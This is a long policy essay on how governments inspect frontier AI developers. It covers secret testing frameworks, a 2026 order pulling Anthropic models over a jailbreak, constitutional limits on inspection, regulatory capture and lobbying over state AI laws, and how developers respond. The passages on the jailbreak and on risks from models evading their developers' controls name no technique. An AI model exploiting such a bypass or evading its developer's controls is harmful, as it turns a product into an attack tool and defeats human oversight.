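Secret rules can favour some companies even when officials don't intend it. The biggest developers have seen the government's unpublished testing framework, while open-source developers have largely had to guess what it contains, as Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Small companies that haven't seen the framework can't prepare for its tests.

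### The case for secrecy and speed

Defenders of the order can make a strong argument that criminals may need only hours to use a jailbreak that turns a public chatbot into a hacking tool, and that a public notice explaining the fault would teach them how. Officials may also know from secret intelligence that a hostile government is looking for this weakness. Jacob Helberg, who designed the administration's Pax Silica programme, defended the curbs in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) as a brief measure to keep infrastructure safe.

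Suppose the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million, and a major attack would do $50 billion of damage. The shutdown would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. Officials with one afternoon to decide could reasonably have believed that it did.

However, the same calculation gets weaker as officials learn more. If attackers could get the same help from several other models, as Anthropic claimed, withdrawing Fable would hardly reduce the danger. The need for speed can justify acting on limited evidence for a few days, but it doesn't explain why the review took more than two weeks. Secrecy also became less necessary. Anthropic described the bypass in general terms on 30 June, after it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government could have published a similar account then.

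The delay also hurt security, because Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did. InfoQ reports that it had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. An industry source told Axios that this would make them more reluctant to buy American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

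Officials had few choices between asking Anthropic to act and forcing the models offline. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues on national-security grounds for intermediate options. In June, for example, an order to block the specific technique or suspend only the hacking-related functions might have reduced the risk with much less disruption.

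Secrecy also affects America's allies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If American agencies had to test each model first, they could keep a newly discovered ability secret while they prepared defences against it. But UK AISI would have less time to test models before release, which would reduce the independent checking that has revealed faults in American models.

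### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that a San Francisco tenant could refuse to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. But the Court made such warrants easy to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence that a particular building breaks the rules if the city has a reasonable plan for inspecting the area.

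In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to workplaces. The owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm had turned away a federal safety inspector, and the Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant to enter the parts of the business closed to the public.

An exception to the warrant requirement covers *closely regulated* industries, whose owners can expect frequent inspections. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed police to search a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant. The Court set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion closely enough to take the place of a warrant.

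The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest lists to police on demand or face criminal penalties, because hotel owners could not have a neutral person review a demand before they were punished for refusing it. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Lower courts have added others, including drug manufacturing.

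Frontier AI would probably not qualify today, because no detailed federal inspection law covers it. But it could qualify later, despite being new. In a 1981 case about mines, the Court pointed out that if only long-regulated industries could qualify, a new and dangerous one such as nuclear power never could.

Even without the exception, Congress could let officials inspect developers under warrants. There are so few frontier developers that an inspection plan could cover all of them every year, leaving officials little room to single one out. Officials also need no warrant to test a public chatbot as any customer could, or to run a deeper test if the developer freely agrees. That agreement is less clearly voluntary if officials have threatened export controls. The Fourth Amendment therefore mainly affects how officials inspect, and is unlikely to prevent a well-designed system.

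### Is prior approval a form of censorship?

A rule that requires official permission before speaking is a *prior restraint*, and American courts presume that such rules violate the First Amendment. The Cato Institute argues that people develop and use AI to express themselves. It warns that officials could punish a company whose model they consider "too woke" or a source of misinformation unless a law limits their authority to the riskiest uses. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission intends to act against AI companies if the agency considers ideological bias in their models deceptive.

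Export controls have raised this problem before. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licence rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a new decision. Developers can still use the court's reasoning as an argument, but it is not binding precedent.

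The argument has several weak points. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers isn't expressing an opinion, even though it works by producing text. The government may also regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, even if the rule incidentally limits some speech. That makes a test of whether a model can take over a network easier to defend than one like the test in China's review of whether a model gives acceptable political answers.

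The First Amendment also limits informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A developer could rely on this ruling if officials threatened it over its model's political answers, but would have a harder time if they threatened it over a hacking tool. Cato's worry about censorship is therefore a better reason to limit what inspectors may test than to forbid inspection.

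### Safeguards against misuse

Both Anthropic and its critics in Congress have asked for clear rules on how the power is used. Days before the June letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told the same committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

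A statute could start by defining what makes a model dangerous enough to stop. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that Amazon found would score low on the first criterion. The company has therefore drafted criteria that would have cleared its own model, which is a good reason for an agency to write the final version.

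The law also needs deadlines. For an ordinary review before release, the developer could go ahead if officials didn't object in time, as drug companies could under the 1938 law. That would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. For a model already on sale, an emergency order could end automatically after a week unless officials justified an extension.

Officials should have to give the developer written reasons and publish a summary that leaves out anything useful to attackers. Reasons make favouritism easier to detect and also improve safety. If Commerce had described the fault in Fable to other developers, they could have checked their own models for it.

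Inspectors will see trade secrets and security weaknesses. The law should punish leaks and stop officials from using what they learn for unrelated purposes, such as a dispute over a Pentagon contract. It should also limit what officials share with competitors and require any company that reports a fault in another company's model to disclose its financial interests to the agency.

A court must be able to enforce all this. Companies can sue, although Cato says they cannot, and Anthropic is already suing over the Pentagon's decision. But the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the law allows, which is harder than showing that the order was unreasonable. Congress could apply the usual rules to these decisions and let a judge read secret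 evidence in private.

The Supreme Court set out a model in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a censor who wanted to ban a film to go to court quickly and prove the case, instead of leaving the distributor to sue. Under a similar rule with a seven-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order before a judge by 19 June, a week before it let any customer use Mythos again.

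## When does industry lobbying obstruct lawful oversight?

Companies need ways to fight officials who misuse their powers, so the law protects lobbying and lawsuits even when they weaken a good rule. That protection does not cover lying to inspectors, withholding legally required records or punishing witnesses. AI companies' lobbying appears to be legal, but even legal lobbying can leave a regulator unable to do its job.

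### What a company may do to resist inspection

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, even for selfish reasons. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers, even though they had paid for misleading publicity. In 1972 the Court warned that misrepresentations have less protection when a court or agency is deciding a particular case. A developer may therefore run an exaggerated advertisement against a bill, but knowingly giving a federal inspector false test results is a crime.

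A business can stop an inspection without obstructing lawful oversight. The Idaho businessman in *Marshall v. Barlow's* turned the inspector away openly, asked a court to rule on his rights, and won. Volkswagen, by contrast, used hidden software to keep inspectors from learning how its cars behaved, and employees destroyed documents once they expected an investigation. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

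Boeing's lobbying on the 2018 aviation law falls between these two cases. Boeing and other manufacturers wanted the FAA to delegate more of its work to them, and Congress agreed that October, about three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash. The law required the FAA, once it had approved a manufacturer's procedures, to fully delegate every function in them unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. It also set the agency a goal of delegating as much as possible. The FAA, which could previously decide what to delegate, therefore had to justify keeping work for itself.

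Boeing had a reasonable argument for delegation, because the FAA was short of experts and delegation had a good safety record. The law also came too late to affect the MAX, which the FAA had approved in 2017. But Boeing's lobbying, though lawful, benefited from deception, because Congress judged that safety record without knowing that two Boeing pilots had deceived the FAA about the MAX's software.

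A law on painkillers weakened oversight more directly. The US Drug Enforcement Administration could immediately suspend a distributor's shipments if they posed an "imminent danger" to public health or safety. After lobbying by drug distributors, Congress redefined this phrase in 2016 to require a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat. The agency's chief administrative law judge later argued that the change made such suspensions almost impossible. The agency had begun using them less before 2016, so the law wasn't the only cause of the decline, but it weakened the agency's only power to stop dangerous shipments quickly.

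These cases suggest asking, of any attempt to influence oversight, whether officials still get the true facts and can still act on them. Volkswagen kept the true facts from officials. No one had to commit a crime to get the painkiller law passed, but it made it harder for officials to act on the facts they had.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes or fix prices. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used more of them and where trucks posed less of a competitive threat to railroads.

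An industry can defeat a rule whose benefits exceed its costs. Suppose that each year an inspection law would cost five developers $40 million each and benefit 200 million people by $2 each. The public would gain $400 million and the developers would lose $200 million. But each developer would be willing to spend up to $40 million a year to defeat the law, while no citizen would have reason to spend more than $2 a year to support it.

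Stigler's theory makes it too easy to find capture, because almost any rule helps some company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked for stronger proof. Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss distinguished *strong capture*, which makes regulation worse than having none, from *weak capture*, which leaves it less useful but still worth having. They used the term *corrosive capture* for cases where an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep out competitors.

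Funding is one way to influence an agency. A legislature can cut an agency's staff without changing its legal duties. Industry fees can replace the lost funding, but they also give companies a say in the agency's work. Drug makers, for example, negotiate with the FDA every five years over the review deadlines that come with their fees.

People also move between regulators and companies. They take useful knowledge with them, but an official who hopes for a company job may hesitate to offend a future employer. Their contacts are also worth money. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for access to the senator as well as for expertise.

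An agency that gets all its information from the companies it oversees may come to see risks as they do, even if no one lies. Campaign money can influence the politicians who write the agency's rules and set its budget. Preemption can take away a regulator's authority altogether.

### The two state bills

California's SB 1047 prompted the first big fight over frontier AI. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it. After legislators accepted some of Anthropic's changes, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it focused on a model's size and cost instead of how people would use it. He could have reached that view without any lobbying, so the veto alone doesn't prove that the opponents' campaign worked.

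New York's RAISE Act provides better evidence, because two versions of the text exist. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 over opposition from the tech trade group NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported. NetChoice and the network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, told her it lacked a clear rationale or demonstrated urgency, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills of this kind.

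In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the text of New York's RAISE Act with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) reported that legislators at first refused, then won back some of what she had removed. For example, eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describes a proposal to give developers 15 days to report an incident, which legislators got back down to 72 hours.

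| | Bill that the legislature passed | Law after the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fines | $10 million to $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No |
| Harm covered | At least 100 serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
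| Test for a "large" developer | Computing used | Revenue |

One change to New York's AI bill lowered the number of victims needed for a risk to count as catastrophic. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California's law uses the same definition. But the bill also lost its ban on risky releases, which was the strongest part of the original version described in MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. Removing the ban moved the law a long way towards what the industry wanted.

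The cause of the move is less clear. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), released an advertisement that week attacking the bill's co-author, Alex Bores. One person who had read Hochul's changes guessed that the super PAC had scared her, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Her office replied that donations have no effect on government decisions. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought Hochul's campaign $250,000, and industry groups had also raised money for her.

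State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's other author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He took part in the negotiations, but he also has a reason to blame outsiders for provisions he lost. Hochul had other possible reasons for the changes. Matching California's law would spare developers two sets of rules, and President Trump was about to threaten states that had strict AI laws. The case meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test, but the evidence that lobbying caused the changes is circumstantial.

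### The order that Trump cancelled in May

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off a ceremony to sign an order on testing AI models when technology executives were already travelling to Washington to watch. The draft invited developers to give the government up to 90 days of access before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

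David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, reportedly called Trump that morning and warned that the order would slow innovation and help China (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Officials had believed Sacks supported the order, but the night before he had begun to worry that a later government could make the voluntary review compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk denied this, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. But sources told Axios that both men had talked with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

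Sacks's worry had some basis, given how officials pressed Anthropic and OpenAI in June, and any citizen may tell the president that an order is a bad idea. The problem is unequal access. Agencies had negotiated the text for weeks, and a former official with investments in the industry could apparently undo that work with a phone call.

Even so, he had limited success. Trump signed a new version 12 days later, with 30 days of access instead of 90. Sean Cooksey, a former lawyer to Vice President Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, called it "practically the same document". The call may not have been decisive either. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, one of Axios' sources said he simply hated regulation, and agencies were still arguing about who should do the testing.

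### AI money in the 2026 elections

By November, the industry's lobbying had become a spending contest between two networks of political committees. One, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Meta funded separate committees that supported candidates friendly to AI.

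NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the two networks' spending and results shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The figures for Meta come from The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which relays a New York Times report.

| Network | Money | Results in Congress |
|---|---|---|
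| Leading the Future | Spent at least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won |
| Public First | Spent more than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Meta's committees | Received $65 million, then refunded $25 million | No overall count |

A tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) counted a lower total, $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, probably because it left out other activities. AI companies' leaders and investors also gave money outside these networks. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election.

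Anthropic accounts for half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit arm has raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company required that its money not go to elections. This condition has limited effect, because a group that can use one donor's money for research and lobbying can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

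The biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a New York Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without gaining an opponent of regulation. The contest also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million.

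After that the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. In one exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

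### Does the money change votes?

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but these rates are almost useless for judging the effect of the money. A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect 42 wins even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future won 41 of 48, and many of its candidates held safe seats.

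Donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against the donors' interests. AI donors had similar disappointments in 2026. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

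Campaign donations can help people get meetings with members of Congress and their senior staff. In a randomised experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters who had all given to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff attended three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

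Access is most useful to people trying to block a bill. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of 98 policy disputes in Washington, found that the richer side had little overall advantage but the side defending existing policy had a large one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point about AI after the election, noting that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

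Win rates would also miss any influence that works through fear. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to write a similar bill, and that decision would not show up in any count. The election may have reduced that fear. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now worry more about voters than about the industry's money. His organisation, Groundwork Collective, supports stricter rules, but his view is consistent with an exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

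### The campaign to override state laws

Since 2025, technology companies have tried to replace state AI laws with one national standard. Their best argument is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so 50 different safety tests would add cost without making it much safer. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December panel that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. He mentioned laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict them from keeping the information needed to do so.

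The CCIA also estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

The industry's first big push was for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December 2025 the president pursued the same goal without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat some state laws as preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends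 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no such power.

The pressure may already have worked in Colorado. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with one that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that this removed important safety and testing requirements. The state gave up those requirements before a court had ruled on either lawsuit, so it didn't find out whether it could have kept them.

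Whether preemption obstructs oversight depends on what replaces the state laws. The ten-year ban would have removed state checks without creating national ones. The June 2026 House draft combined a three-year override with federal audits and would have let state attorneys general enforce the new standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI", and the draft would have stopped states from responding to new dangers during that time. But companies would have faced more checks than they do now.

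Fiefia had faced federal pressure himself. His HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that children could use. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had backed the bill without dissent, but it never passed the Senate. Accounts differ on whether it died there or Fiefia withdrew it. He beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

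Officials, not companies, sent that letter, and they are allowed to argue with a state legislature. The December order gave Utah a financial reason to listen, although nobody has shown that this decided the outcome. The evidence doesn't establish industry capture either. The White House wanted the same result as many technology companies, but Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that the companies acted to bring about the letter. The president's advisers may simply have wanted one national policy.

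### Mistral and the European AI Act

In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that other AI products build on. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties. The proposal suited Mistral, a young French AI company that had lobbied against such rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder.

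O knew the officials and the subject, so the case is a clear example of staff moving from government to industry. But the French government also wanted a national competitor to the American companies and could have taken the same position without him. The lobbying mostly failed, because the final Act made the rules for these models binding.

### When companies ask for rules

Critics also accuse large companies of the opposite strategy, asking for regulation because it would shut out smaller rivals. Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the FTC, gave the idea its usual name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists argued publicly, on moral grounds, for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited from the same laws because legal shops had to close.

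Andreessen applied this theory to AI in 2023, calling executives who ask for regulation the bootleggers. His firm invests in smaller AI companies that such rules might burden. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has likewise warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that create an anticompetitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

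The warning is plausible because some compliance costs are the same for every company. A $20 million safety programme costs a developer with $40 billion in annual sales 0.05 percent of its revenue, but it costs one with $100 million in sales 20 percent. The details of a rule can remove large companies' advantage. SB 53, for example, does little to keep start-ups out because it has a revenue threshold. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model would be a much greater barrier to them.

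A company's support for a particular bill is better evidence that it accepts oversight than a speech in favour of regulation. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but the next year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. OpenAI may sincerely prefer national law, but a company would also act this way if it wanted credit for supporting regulation without having to comply with any soon.

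Anthropic funds a group that campaigns for stricter rules on large developers, including Anthropic. This looks less like an attempt to exclude start-ups, but the company could still benefit if the rules required what it already does and its rivals don't. Supporting a duty that would burden Anthropic more than its competitors, or an auditor it could neither choose nor dismiss, would be stronger evidence of sincerity. Internal documents would be better still, because a congressional committee that obtained a company's lobbying plans could see whether executives had discussed reducing accidents or slowing down a competitor.

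A company can propose a good rule even if it wants to hold back competitors. If inspections catch a dangerous fault that competition and lawsuits would have missed, the public is safer whatever the company hoped to gain. Legislators can keep the useful part of the proposal and reduce the company's advantage by exempting small developers whose models pose little risk, or by funding the tests with fees that rise with revenue.

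## When should a developer accept, negotiate or contest inspection?

When officials want to examine a developer's models, the best response depends on whether a law requires the inspection, officials have only asked for it, or they have demanded it without clear legal authority. In every case, the company can object without hiding anything.

### When the law requires inspection

A developer should normally comply with a lawful inspection even if it dislikes the law. Inspectors may find a fault that the developer's engineers missed, and in the European Union refusing could lead to a large fine.

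A developer can negotiate the details of an inspection. It might ask inspectors to work in a secure room instead of taking copies of the model's weights. If it thinks they have exceeded their authority, it can ask a court to decide, as an Idaho businessman did in *Marshall v. Barlow's*.

Going to court is harder to justify when products change as fast as AI models do. A developer that fought an inspection for six months could lose and still have avoided inspection for the entire time it sold the model. But if inspectors see a trade secret they had no right to see, a court can't undo the disclosure. A fair compromise would be for the developer to hand over the undisputed material at once, give the disputed records to the court, and delay the model's release until a judge rules.

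A developer that objects to the whole purpose of a law, such as China's tests of political answers, can stay out of that market.

### When officials ask but can't compel

UK AISI's tests and the US government's reviews of up to 30 days require the developer's consent. Developers get expert help if they agree, and may struggle to justify a refusal after an accident.

Before it agrees, the developer should get written terms covering how long the test will last, which version of the model the testers will get, who may see the results and what happens after a bad one. Otherwise it may find that by agreeing to a test it has agreed to wait for permission. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that this had already happened by late June 2026. Officials had no safety standard that a model could meet, so he expected them to refuse every request for a general release. He was too pessimistic, since Fable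 and GPT-5.6 were both on general sale by 9 July, but he was right that developers didn't know what they had to do.

Developers also complained about the lack of a consistent process. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as saying that handling releases "in an ad hoc fashion isn't very sustainable in the longer term". Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said that the government was testing models before it had finished its framework, and asked for a consistent process.

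Refusing an inspection makes most sense when the test would be too limited to justify the reassurance it would give customers. The developer could instead agree on condition that any announcement states the test's limits.

### When the demand may be unlawful

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off and publicly disputed the order. That was reasonable, since officials might have known about a danger that the company didn't.

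A developer that obeys an inspection order can still ask for written reasons, an end date and a narrower order. It can also sue while it obeys. If it only waits for the order to end, no court rules on whether the order was legal, and officials can use the same power against the next company. Every developer would benefit from a ruling, but each would prefer that another pay for the lawsuit and risk angering the government.

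A clear statute would make such disputes rarer. LawAI, a legal think tank, called June's bipartisan House draft the first serious attempt to deal with the dangers of frontier AI in a transparent and legally sound way.

Some doubtful demands don't deserve even temporary obedience. If officials ordered a developer to change its model's political answers, nobody would be in danger while a court considered the matter, so it should refuse openly and explain why.

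### Why a firm may want a rule that it won't follow alone

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to let inspectors examine their next model. An inspection costs a firm $100 million, mostly through delay. If only one firm accepts, it loses another $300 million in business to its rival. Every uninspected model also adds $150 million to each firm's expected losses, because the public would blame the whole industry for an accident. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

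| | Firm B accepts | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A accepts | A −100, B −100 | A −550, B +150 |
| Firm A refuses | A +150, B −550 | A −300, B −300 |

Firm A is $250 million better off refusing, whatever Firm B does. Firm B is in the same position, so both refuse and lose $300 million each, although they would have lost only $100 million each if both had accepted. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A law that fined firms more than $250 million for refusing would make acceptance the better choice for both. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, would be too small to change either firm's choice.

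The rule is less attractive when the law doesn't cover some rivals. If foreign developers took $200 million of business from each firm during the inspections, the two firms would be no better off than if neither had accepted them.

A company can therefore sincerely want a stricter rule for everyone than it follows by itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help develop later models, except for safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

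The firms could agree among themselves, but antitrust law makes this risky. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying some useful forms of coordination "will require government support". OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should start on safety measures without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*.

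A company that expects Congress never to act can also use the dilemma as an excuse, so the details of the laws a developer proposes matter more than its general support for regulation.

### Anthropic's changing proposals

In June 2025 Amodei asked only for a national transparency standard. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he also opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. A year later, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have missed them, but that the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview showed the risks had arrived. He now wanted compulsory tests like those for aircraft, and for the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

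The rules proposed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Independent evaluators would assess the risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, and publish a review. The framework included several options for stopping a dangerous model, one of which would require the agency to go to court. Anthropic also said Congress should leave state laws alone unless the federal rules at least matched the framework's strongest measures.

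In October, Anthropic privately gave members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its contents, based on a Politico report. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

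Anthropic said the bill represented its June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. This is only partly true. The framework did mention court enforcement, and Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved because it had recently had to switch off two models. But the framework would have let the agency act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe, while the bill requires an "imminent" one. That is much harder to prove, because a model might be able to help build a weapon for months before anyone tried to use it that way. The bill would also override state laws in return for weaker federal powers than Anthropic had said would justify doing so.

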